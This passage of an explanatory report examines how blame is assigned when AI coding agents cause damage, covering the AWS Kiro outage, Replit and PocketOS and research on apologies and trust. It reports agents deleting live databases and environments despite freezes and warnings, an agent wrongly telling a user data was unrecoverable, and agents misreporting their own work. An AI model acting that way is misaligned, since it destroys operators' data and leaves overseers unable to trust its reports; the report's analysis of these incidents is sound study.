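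Deceiving people about the loss of a week's work would need careful ethical review. A cheaper alternative would be to interview operators soon after actual incidents and show the incident logs to onlookers. The losses would be real, but operators who believed they were at fault might be less willing to take part.

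## What agents, vendors and commentators say caused the damage

Operators rarely watch the agent take the damaging step. They piece together the cause afterwards from the agent's answers to their questions, their vendors' explanations and press coverage.

### Asking the agent why it did it

Jer Crane named his post about PocketOS after the agent's written "confession". A language model produces such a text as it does any other, by adding one small piece at a time to the text it receives. When an operator asks why the agent deleted a volume, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the question, and the model continues with a likely answer. If the commands are still in that conversation, the answer can describe them correctly. But the conversation doesn't contain the calculations that produced the commands, so the model can only infer its reasons, much as another reader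 of the conversation would.

The question put to a model also influences its answer. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* brings up a conversation in which ChatGPT supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The conversation never took place, so an apology for that advice can't come from a memory of giving it.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They set two copies of the same model against each other and gave each a made-up account of the moves both had just made. Each copy could then apologise and give a reason before choosing its next move. Any apology was therefore for a move the model had not actually made.

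GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they read that they had defected, and they usually cooperated next. Mistral Large 3 also apologised when it read that it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. In all 30 such trials without further history, both copies apologised and then defected. Models that gave the same reason could also behave differently. When models that had supposedly defected gave "repair trust" as their reason, both players then cooperated in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.8, but only 23% with Mistral.

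An operator therefore can't tell from an apology whether the agent will behave differently. The apology doesn't retrain the model, and unless the harness saves a note or someone changes the setup, the next session starts under the same conditions.

### What the logs can show

A harness's log can show which commands the agent sent, what the tools returned and whether anyone approved a step. The infrastructure provider's log can confirm which credential came with a request. Some logs also keep what the model wrote before it acted. That text is better evidence of the model's reasons than a later confession, because the model had it in context when it produced the command, but it may leave out something that influenced the choice.

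Agents' reports about ordinary work are often wrong too. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something. That figure covers only those episodes, not all of the agents' work. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the episodes became less frequent.

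In 11.56% of episodes, the agent misdiagnosed a technical problem, for example by treating a build failure in one file as a fault in the cache. Operators ask for a similar kind of diagnosis after an accident, when they want to know why something broke.

Logs don't always show the cause either. For misreported work, about 48% of the cause labels were "cannot determine". Tang and colleagues suggest also recording snapshots of the project, since the conversation often leaves out the state of the agent's working files.

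### What an apology does to the person reading it

An AI's apology can affect people even if it is poor evidence of what went wrong. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) describes an experiment in which 512 people in China imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and getting advice that conflicted with what they knew. The AI then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and recovered only to 3.88 after the explanation.

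| Trust after the explanation | AI blames itself | AI blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| Human-like doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |

Accepting fault helped by about half a point in the ordinary chat window and made no real difference with a human-like doctor. The explanation had a much larger effect on what people thought had gone wrong. Participants who read that the AI had retrieved inaccurate information averaged 6.29 out of 7 when asked whether it had, compared with 3.54 among those who read that the user was at fault. Chen and colleagues asked this only to check that participants had noticed the difference. Participants had no logs to consult, and an operator who has only the agent's explanation is in much the same position.

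The research review *AI Apology* (2024) also finds that systems generally regain more trust by accepting fault than by blaming the user. However, one study it covers found that blaming the user made people less likely to trust the system too much. A system that readily accepts fault could instead keep an operator's trust higher than its record justifies.

People also seem to like apologies that explain the error, although the explanation is the part that deserves the most suspicion. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between a chatbot's bare apology, one that expressed sympathy and one that explained the error. They generally preferred the explanation, though sympathy did better after a biased answer, and no type was clearly preferred after an invented citation. The chatbot fixed its error in every scenario, which an agent often can't do after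 deleting data.

An explanation can also shift blame to people. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who read a hiring system's discriminatory explanation blamed its developer and user more, but did not blame the system more. An agent's confession that mentions an unprotected token might likewise lead readers to blame whoever left the token there.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had made no response to its first failure.

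### The Kiro disruption

Vendors' accounts are harder to check when the vendor holds the logs. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

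The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, though such changes normally required it. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another involving AI as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a post on its site that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and had prompted no customer inquiries. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China, which is equally accurate but makes the interruption sound less limited. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests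 authorisation before acting.

The two sides also disagree about the other outage. The Decoder links it to a different Amazon tool, Q Developer, while Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes it as another Kiro incident. Amazon first said the outage hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't resolve this because, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never released its internal report on the December outage.

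AWS afterwards added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with a simple user error. But peer review is a reasonable response to excessive access, whether a person or an agent has it. The new rule is better evidence against blaming one engineer, because the company decides which changes need a second reviewer.

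The user in "user error" worked for Amazon, so the phrase blamed someone inside the company rather than one of its products. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The first claim is right about access, because a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment.

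The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The misconfigured access explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why the agent attempted it. AI's involvement would be a coincidence only if an engineer or another tool doing the same job were about as likely to attempt the deletion.

Amazon would be right that the choice of tool makes no difference if Kiro wrongly deleted live environments as often as engineers with the same access do. But if, to use invented numbers, engineers did so in 1 of every 10,000 changes and Kiro in 1 of every 1,000, the same permissions would be ten times as dangerous with Kiro, and lowering its error rate to the engineers' level would remove 90% of that risk. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no error rates in its statement.

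Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error but didn't. If the Financial Times's account is accurate, the agent's choice, the broad access and the lack of a second approval were each necessary for the outage. However, one outage isn't enough evidence that agents make this mistake more often than people do. Human engineers also rebuild faulty environments, and some would presumably have made the same choice.

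A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

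In another statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Both descriptions could apply to the same chain of events, in which the agent gave bad advice, the engineer acted on it and the systems failed to contain the result. But the advice was part of that chain, so "unrelated to AI" goes too far. The deleted reference is weaker evidence, since Amazon might have removed it either to hide a problem or to correct a draft.

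### What each party gains from its explanation

Most accidents with agents have several real causes, so a company that mentions only the causes someone else controls can mislead people without saying anything false.

| Party | Explanation that suits it | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The harness or permissions were unsafe | Protects the model's reputation in every product that uses it |
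| Tool vendor | The model chose badly, or the customer turned off approvals | Keeps subscribers and avoids claims |
| Infrastructure provider | The request came with a valid credential | Avoids compensation and a costly redesign |
| Security seller | The customer lacked controls | Sells the missing controls |
| Customer | The suppliers' safeguards failed | Strengthens a claim and reassures its own customers |

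These interests can also lead a model developer to readily admit that an old model was reckless, if it has a safer one to sell. A security company can be right that controls were missing, as they were at PocketOS, and still exaggerate how much its own product would have helped. In the Kiro case, Amazon was the tool vendor, the infrastructure provider and the customer, so no other company in the dispute had an obvious reason to publish the logs.

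Vendors can't count on the public to blame the machine instead of them. In a service-robot experiment reported in *Users taking the blame?*, participants rated the firm's responsibility at 4.61 on average when the service succeeded and 5.66 when it failed. The robot's average rating rose from 4.63 to 5.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

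The research on apologies suggests that a vendor might regain more trust by admitting fault. But an admission could help a customer who sues, and it applies to every other customer with the same product, while blaming one customer's settings limits the problem to that customer.

Statements against a party's own interest therefore deserve more weight. Examples are the Railway employee's concession about how customers create tokens, which supported part of Crane's complaint, and Amazon's remark that its systems had let an error spread.

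### Headlines in which the AI acts

Journalists described the Kiro disruption very differently. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* refers to "blundering AI agents", while Gizmodo's headline reports that Amazon blamed humans. Slashdot framed the cause as a question in *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?*, which opens with an update giving Amazon's denial.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that phrases such as "the AI decided" can draw attention away from the people and organisations responsible, but notes that the effects of such language still need controlled research. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such effects in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, referring to how models "think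 and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

Across both technologies, the results suggested that the wording had little or no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive about its effect on the rankings of the user and the AI. Hou and colleagues also gave 97 of their 815 participants articles warning of catastrophe, to check that reading could change opinions. Those articles made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but didn't noticeably change how they ranked users or developers. The rankings may be hard to change, which makes the lack of an effect from wording less informative.

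The articles were also neutral explainers, and participants judged harms separate from what they had read. In a news story about an outage, the wording describes the event that readers are judging. Readers of "The agent decided to delete the environment" also learn who picked the harmful action, which strongly affected blame on the AI in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hack story. The choice of facts in a report probably matters more than whether its verbs sound human. Two readers would have good reason to blame different parties if one learned only that Kiro chose the deletion and the other only that an engineer had excessive permissions.

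Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, found that people regained trust faster after an error by a system described as self-learning "AI" than by one described as a rule-based "algorithmic" system. Participants thought the algorithmic system was more likely to repeat its error. Explaining the error helped trust in that system catch up. The experiments varied the descriptions along with the labels, so the word "AI" alone may not have this effect. The expectation that AI will learn from its error is also a poor fit for a coding agent, because its model usually stays the same until the developer releases a new version.

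## Whether one failure counts against one model or against all AI

An operator who blames the model for a deleted database might hold the failure against only that version of the model, against everything its developer makes, or against AI agents in general. Psychologists have measured how much confidence people lose in an algorithm that makes a mistake and, in separate experiments, how much they lose in other algorithms that weren't involved.

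### Losing confidence in the algorithm that failed

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it with simple statistical models in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details.

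One group of participants made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. A second group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Their confidence ratings, from 1 to 5, help explain why.

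| | Saw no predictions | Saw their own | Saw the model's | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model make mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it by about half a point, while seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern of choices in a task about air travel, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They also found it when participants chose between the model and a stranger, though participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves. If that difference reflects discomfort with being replaced, programmers may judge coding agents especially harshly.

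High expectations probably explain part of the reaction. In the larger of the two air-travel studies, participants guessed how many of the 50 US states they and the model would each rank perfectly by number of departing passengers. People who had seen no predictions expected about 30 from the model and 17 from themselves, when the true figures were about 6 and 2. Those who had seen the model's predictions expected only 15 from it, and those who had seen their own expected 8 from themselves. Both estimates roughly halved, so by this measure people were proportionally no harsher on the model. The estimate for the model dropped by more states because it started higher, and the same might happen with an agent sold as a substitute for a skilled programmer.

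### How a little control restores use

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its predictions. Participants were told that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use it. Of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half of the predictions.

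In a second study, people chose the model more often when they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not change its predictions, 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles and 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10. In a third study, people who had been free to adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was superior and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

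Approval prompts give operators a similar chance to intervene, although approving a command is different from adjusting a number. If operators react the same way, prompts could restore their confidence in an agent without making it much safer. This is more of a concern because Anthropic found that users approve most of these prompts.

### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. This is compatible with the aversion found in the 2015 experiments, because most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose the model too. Aversion in those experiments was mainly a reaction to seeing mistakes. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) points out that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant by default to use machine decisions.

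Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that whether people prefer AI or a human depends on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people prefer a human if either condition fails. Repairing a credential needs little tailoring, so an operator's preference would depend mainly on how capable the agent seems, and deleting a database would make it seem less capable.

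Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). The aversion varied with the task and with what researchers called the system. They argue that it is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. People's reactions to a statistical model in 2015 are therefore weak evidence of how strongly operators react to a coding agent now.

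People also probably don't always draw stronger conclusions from a machine's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 participants identical sequences of results, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher past success rate changed participants' beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human. This suggests that a run of good results may do less to rebuild trust in an agent than in a colleague. It doesn't directly contradict algorithm aversion, since participants were forming beliefs about a track record, not choosing whom to rely on.

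Operators who ask a chatbot whether to trust an algorithm or a human expert could get inconsistent answers. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that eight models from 2024 or earlier rated human experts more trustworthy than algorithms, but bet on the algorithm more often when shown the records of both.

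### From one algorithm to another

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could reject the model only by relying on a person, so people who distrusted that one model would have made the same choice as people who distrusted all algorithms. This difference matters for AI agents because an operator can usually choose another company's agent.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference*, measured this spread of distrust in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. One experiment used the real case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, and the second group rated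 how likely another person was to do so. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people.

The gap was also about half a point in a representative American sample judging social security calculations. Participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then said how inclined they were to apply for benefits that another of the same kind would calculate. Those who read about an algorithm's failure were less inclined to apply.

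These ratings alone don't prove that distrust spread from one algorithm to another. Participants may have already expected algorithms to do the job badly, and the main experiments had no group that rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure. In some of these experiments, Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, and the gap remained. But that figure didn't separate algorithms' calculations from people's, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms made more of the errors.

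The experiments on similarity are more convincing. In one with 502 participants, people rated algorithms as more alike than human employees (5.60 versus 4.46 out of 7). This perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Longoni and colleagues attribute the perceived similarity to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, whose differences they know from experience.

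Another experiment changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common.

| Expected failure, from 1 to 7 | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that the group varies widely | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information removed most of the gap, and what remained was not statistically significant. If participants had simply thought that algorithms were bad at this work, learning that the algorithms differed from one another should have had less effect. However, the passage told them outright that the algorithms would be hard to treat as one group. A vendor's claim that its model is unlike its rivals' might persuade fewer people because it comes from an interested party.

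Human oversight also lowered the rating. Participants rated the likelihood of an error at 4.30 when the second algorithm would only help a person who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight prevents transference. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which would lower the rating even if they thought both algorithms were equally bad.

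### A failed algorithm or a failed brand

An AI product is also a brand, which could make people less likely to conclude from its failure that other AI will fail too. In a further experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same miscalculated benefits to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Those who read about a brand mostly assumed that people had made its decisions, so they may have seen its failure as a human one.

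The experiment didn't include a brand that sells AI. Readers might think of one company's product when told that "Cursor" deleted a database, but of AI in general when told that "an AI agent" did it. News reports about PocketOS used both descriptions, sometimes in the same headline.

Longoni and colleagues also cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that a brand's reputation suffered less when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did, because people held the algorithm less responsible. Together, the findings suggest that a vendor could protect its name by blaming "the AI", while the failure also counts against its competitors. This would work less well for a company like Anthropic, whose brand is closely identified with its models.

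### When one assistant behaves badly

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison that the transference experiments lacked, a version of the story without any wrongdoing. In the immoral version, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffers and their managers scold them. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and everyone carries on working. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally in various ways.

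The first study had 720 participants and described the assistant as either a chatbot or a human. The second had 684 and named the assistant Ezal in both the AI and human versions. It also widened the groups being rated from assistants to all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the immoral story than after the neutral one. The last column is the group's rise divided by the assistant's.

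| Assistant | Rise for the assistant | Group | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Unnamed human | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first study, misconduct counted against the group for both chatbots and humans, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. In the second, it counted against AIs in general but had no significant effect on opinions of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see all AIs as alike and human assistants as fairly alike, but see humans as a whole as very varied.

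Even in the first study, the share of a chatbot's bad reputation that spread to its group was about twice the share for a human, though Manoli and colleagues did not test that ratio. For AI, the share was lower in the second study, where the assistant had a name and the group was broader, so people may make some distinctions between AI systems. The comparison is loose because the second study also asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs, and any of these changes could have affected the ratings.

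The "double standard" they describe is that one case of sabotage changed participants' opinions of AIs more than their opinions of humans. Participants already knew many good and bad humans, so another bad one told them little. They still rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally: those who had read about the AI's sabotage rated AIs in general at 3.61, while those who had read about the human's sabotage rated humans at 4.15.

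The harm was intentional, as in the bank-hack story. An intentional act is stronger evidence of character than an accidental deletion, so people might generalise from the two differently.

### What operators would do if models seemed alike or distinct

If an operator sees all AI systems as alike, one agent's failure should make them less willing to delegate to any agent, and changing vendor would seem pointless. If they think models have distinct characters, they should use the failed agent's model less, which could even benefit its competitors. An operator could also blame the harness. The next table shows where confidence should fall after a failure for each of these beliefs.

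| Belief | Same model, different harness | Newer version, same harness | Rival's model, same harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI agents are alike | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Each developer's models share a character | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Each version has its own character | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The harness caused the failure | Little change | Falls | Falls |

Participants in the studies by Longoni and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues judged either another unnamed algorithm or a whole group. The results can therefore show that distrust spreads beyond the system that failed, but not whether it extends to a new version of that system or to another company's systems.

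The closest evidence on knowledgeable users is mixed. Longoni and colleagues repeated their experiment with 202 people who had trained or worked in technology, and the gap was again about half a point. In the study of perceived similarity, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms also made no significant difference. But in a separate study, the gap was significant only among people who were relatively uncomfortable with new technology, and most developers who give an agent access to their systems are presumably comfortable with new technology.

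Technical knowledge also differs from experience with several models. Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not cover everyday familiarity with AI products such as Alexa and Siri. Someone who has used Claude, GPT and Gemini for the same work has seen how far they differ, and this kind of information removed most of the transference in the benefits experiment. Experienced operators are therefore more likely than onlookers to hold a failure against one model rather than all AI, although they could also learn that the models make similar mistakes.

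To attribute a failure to a particular model version or harness, operators also need to know which ones they were running. Most of the coding-session logs that Tang and colleagues collected don't record which model the agent used. A developer reviewing a failure from such a log alone may know the product's name but not the model's, and so blame the whole product.

### How far distrust ought to spread

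Users can reasonably trust other models less after one fails, to the extent that the models are likely to fail in the same way. The models that Wang and colleagues compared acted on the wrong target about equally often, so an operator whose agent mistakes a live database for a test copy has good reason to be wary of the others too. The models differed much more in how often they followed untrusted instructions, so an operator who is equally wary after that kind of failure could reject a much safer model.

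Distrust can also spread too far within one company's models. Anthropic found large differences between versions of Claude Mythos, and Qu and colleagues found large differences between harnesses running the same model. An operator could therefore be wrong to hold one failure against the next version or against the same model in another product.

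## When blame leads operators to change vendor

Operators who stop trusting a product may leave it, but they may also complain, ask for a refund, change their settings or carry on as before. Research on ordinary product failures helps predict which kinds of blame make customers leave.

### Causes that give customers a reason to leave

Bernard Weiner's attribution theory classifies causes by three properties. When a product fails, locus is whether the cause lies with the buyer or the seller, stability is whether the cause is likely to last, and controllability is whether somebody could have prevented it. Folkes applied this approach to faulty products in *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure* (1984). In *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior* (2000), Weiner links stability to how satisfied people expect to be with a product in future, and controllability to whom they hold responsible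 and whether they retaliate.

Together, these ideas predict that customers are most likely to leave when they think the damage came from a lasting fault that was the seller's and could have been avoided. They have a practical reason to leave because a lasting fault could cause the same damage again, and they are angry because the seller could have avoided it. Customers might therefore be furious about a careless mistake but have little to gain from leaving once the seller has fixed it.

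In *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality*, 366 consumers rated a brand lowest when the brand had caused a product's failure, higher when a natural disaster had, and highest when the consumer had, although the severity of the outcome altered this pattern. *Why didn't it work out?* examined 448 real cases of bank customers who stayed or left after a service failure. Whether the failure seemed intentional helped to explain who left, and it affected how well remedies such as compensation, apologies and explanations worked. Blame can also lead people to speak out instead of leaving. *Attributional Influences on Consumers' Desires To Communicate About Products* connects the same three properties to whether customers complain to a company or warn other people.

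For an AI agent, the prediction depends on which part the operator blames.

| What the operator blames | How long the cause is likely to last | What the operator could replace |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices | Until the developer releases a better version | The model, if the tool offers others |
| The harness's instructions or approval prompts | Until the tool vendor changes them | The tool, perhaps keeping the model |
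| Overly powerful tokens, or backups stored with the data | Until the infrastructure provider redesigns them | The infrastructure provider |
| Their own permissions or backups | Until they fix them | Nothing that a vendor supplies |

Crane's reaction to the PocketOS deletion fits this. He traced Railway's failures to the design of its platform, so they were Railway's responsibility, avoidable and likely to persist. He urged readers to reconsider using Railway. Railway later added a delay to deletions made through its API, which removed part of the practical reason for leaving.

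Some vendors are also easier to replace than others. An operator can change the model in Cursor from a menu, but moving a live database to another provider is a project that can itself go wrong. An operator who blames everyone equally will therefore probably replace the model first.

### When an algorithm causes the harm instead of an employee

In most of the experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), people judged a company less harshly for a harmful error when an algorithm had made it than when a person had. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment firm. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated the firm about the same whether it used algorithms or employees (5.55 and 5.31 out of 7). When an error had lost clients' money, they rated it 4.55 if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had.

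Participants' behaviour followed the same pattern. In another experiment, a retailer apologised for an offensive headline in a fundraising campaign. Participants then donated an average of 21 cents of their $1.50 fee through the retailer if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if managers had. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see it as less able to think and intend. In their study of a car recall, this accounted for only part of the difference.

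The leniency disappeared or reversed under some conditions. The table shows the brand's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, after each kind of error. The experiments on names and machine learning each had a single human group, so the group's rating appears twice.

| What participants read | Algorithm's error | Person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment algorithm without a name | 4.25 | 3.63 |
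| Investment algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Ordinary algorithm choosing tweets | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Machine-learning algorithm choosing tweets | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Fashion stylist that doesn't interact with customers | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Fashion stylist that interacts with customers | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Judging university applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Judging university applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
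| Carmaker responds with more technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Carmaker responds with more human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

People were generally more lenient about an algorithm's error than a person's, but that leniency disappeared if the algorithm had a name, used machine learning or interacted with people. A coding agent such as Claude Code does all three, so its maker shouldn't expect much leniency. People were harsher on the algorithm's error than on a person's only when the algorithm judged personality or when human supervision was promised.

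The result for supervision may reflect a preference for remedies that match the source of the error, since participants also preferred human supervision after a human error. The result otherwise looks odd, because Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer mistakes from an algorithm when a person made the final decision. A preference for matching remedies would favour a vendor that repairs the part that failed.

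The participants in these experiments were more like PocketOS's customers than like PocketOS. They judged a company that had chosen to use an algorithm, as the rental firms might judge PocketOS for using an agent. An operator, however, has chosen the agent and pays for it. The experiments also measured opinions and small acts such as donations, so they can't show how many customers would cancel.

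### Replit and the customer who came back

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent builds and runs it. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, and he posted about the project on X as he worked. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr's own account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

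Lemkin blamed Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that he asked on X how anybody could use it for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying he would "never trust @Replit again". According to The Stack (2025), the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but none of the posts it quotes mentions Anthropic or its models. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature he had believed was unavailable.

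Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV (2025) reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

SaaStr said the biggest problem was that Replit had used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on the test version could destroy customer records. SaaStr asked, "Our fault?" and then explained that nobody there had imagined such an arrangement. On this view, the main cause was an avoidable design choice by Replit, and the problem would have persisted if Replit had kept that design.

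Lemkin nevertheless stayed with Replit. A news report in the AI Incident Database says he resumed using it on 19 July, a day before Masad's post, though he already knew that Replit was promising improvements. Tom's Hardware reports that he praised the improvements enthusiastically when Masad announced them. By late 2025, according to SaaStr (2025), he had built more than ten live applications on Replit. He later blamed his failed first attempt on his own choice to start with too complex an app and on an agent that was still "too immature", both temporary causes.

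Replit's changes fit the theory's account of why a customer would stay, but they can't explain why Lemkin went back before he had them. He also stayed even though SaaStr complained that users still couldn't enforce a true freeze on changes. Convenience may explain more. In SaaStr (2026), Lemkin says that with command-line coding tools he would have to make every decision about databases, hosting, backups and logins himself, while Replit provides all of these.

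He was also an unusual customer because his large audience gave Replit a strong reason to satisfy him. He later gave a talk at Replit about his apps and interviewed Masad at SaaStr's 2026 conference. Other customers who read his posts may have left, or decided not to join, without telling anyone.

### Complaints about models that had not changed

Operators may also leave because a model seems to have gotten worse. In two such cases, Anthropic confirmed that users were getting worse results but traced the problem to something other than the trained model.

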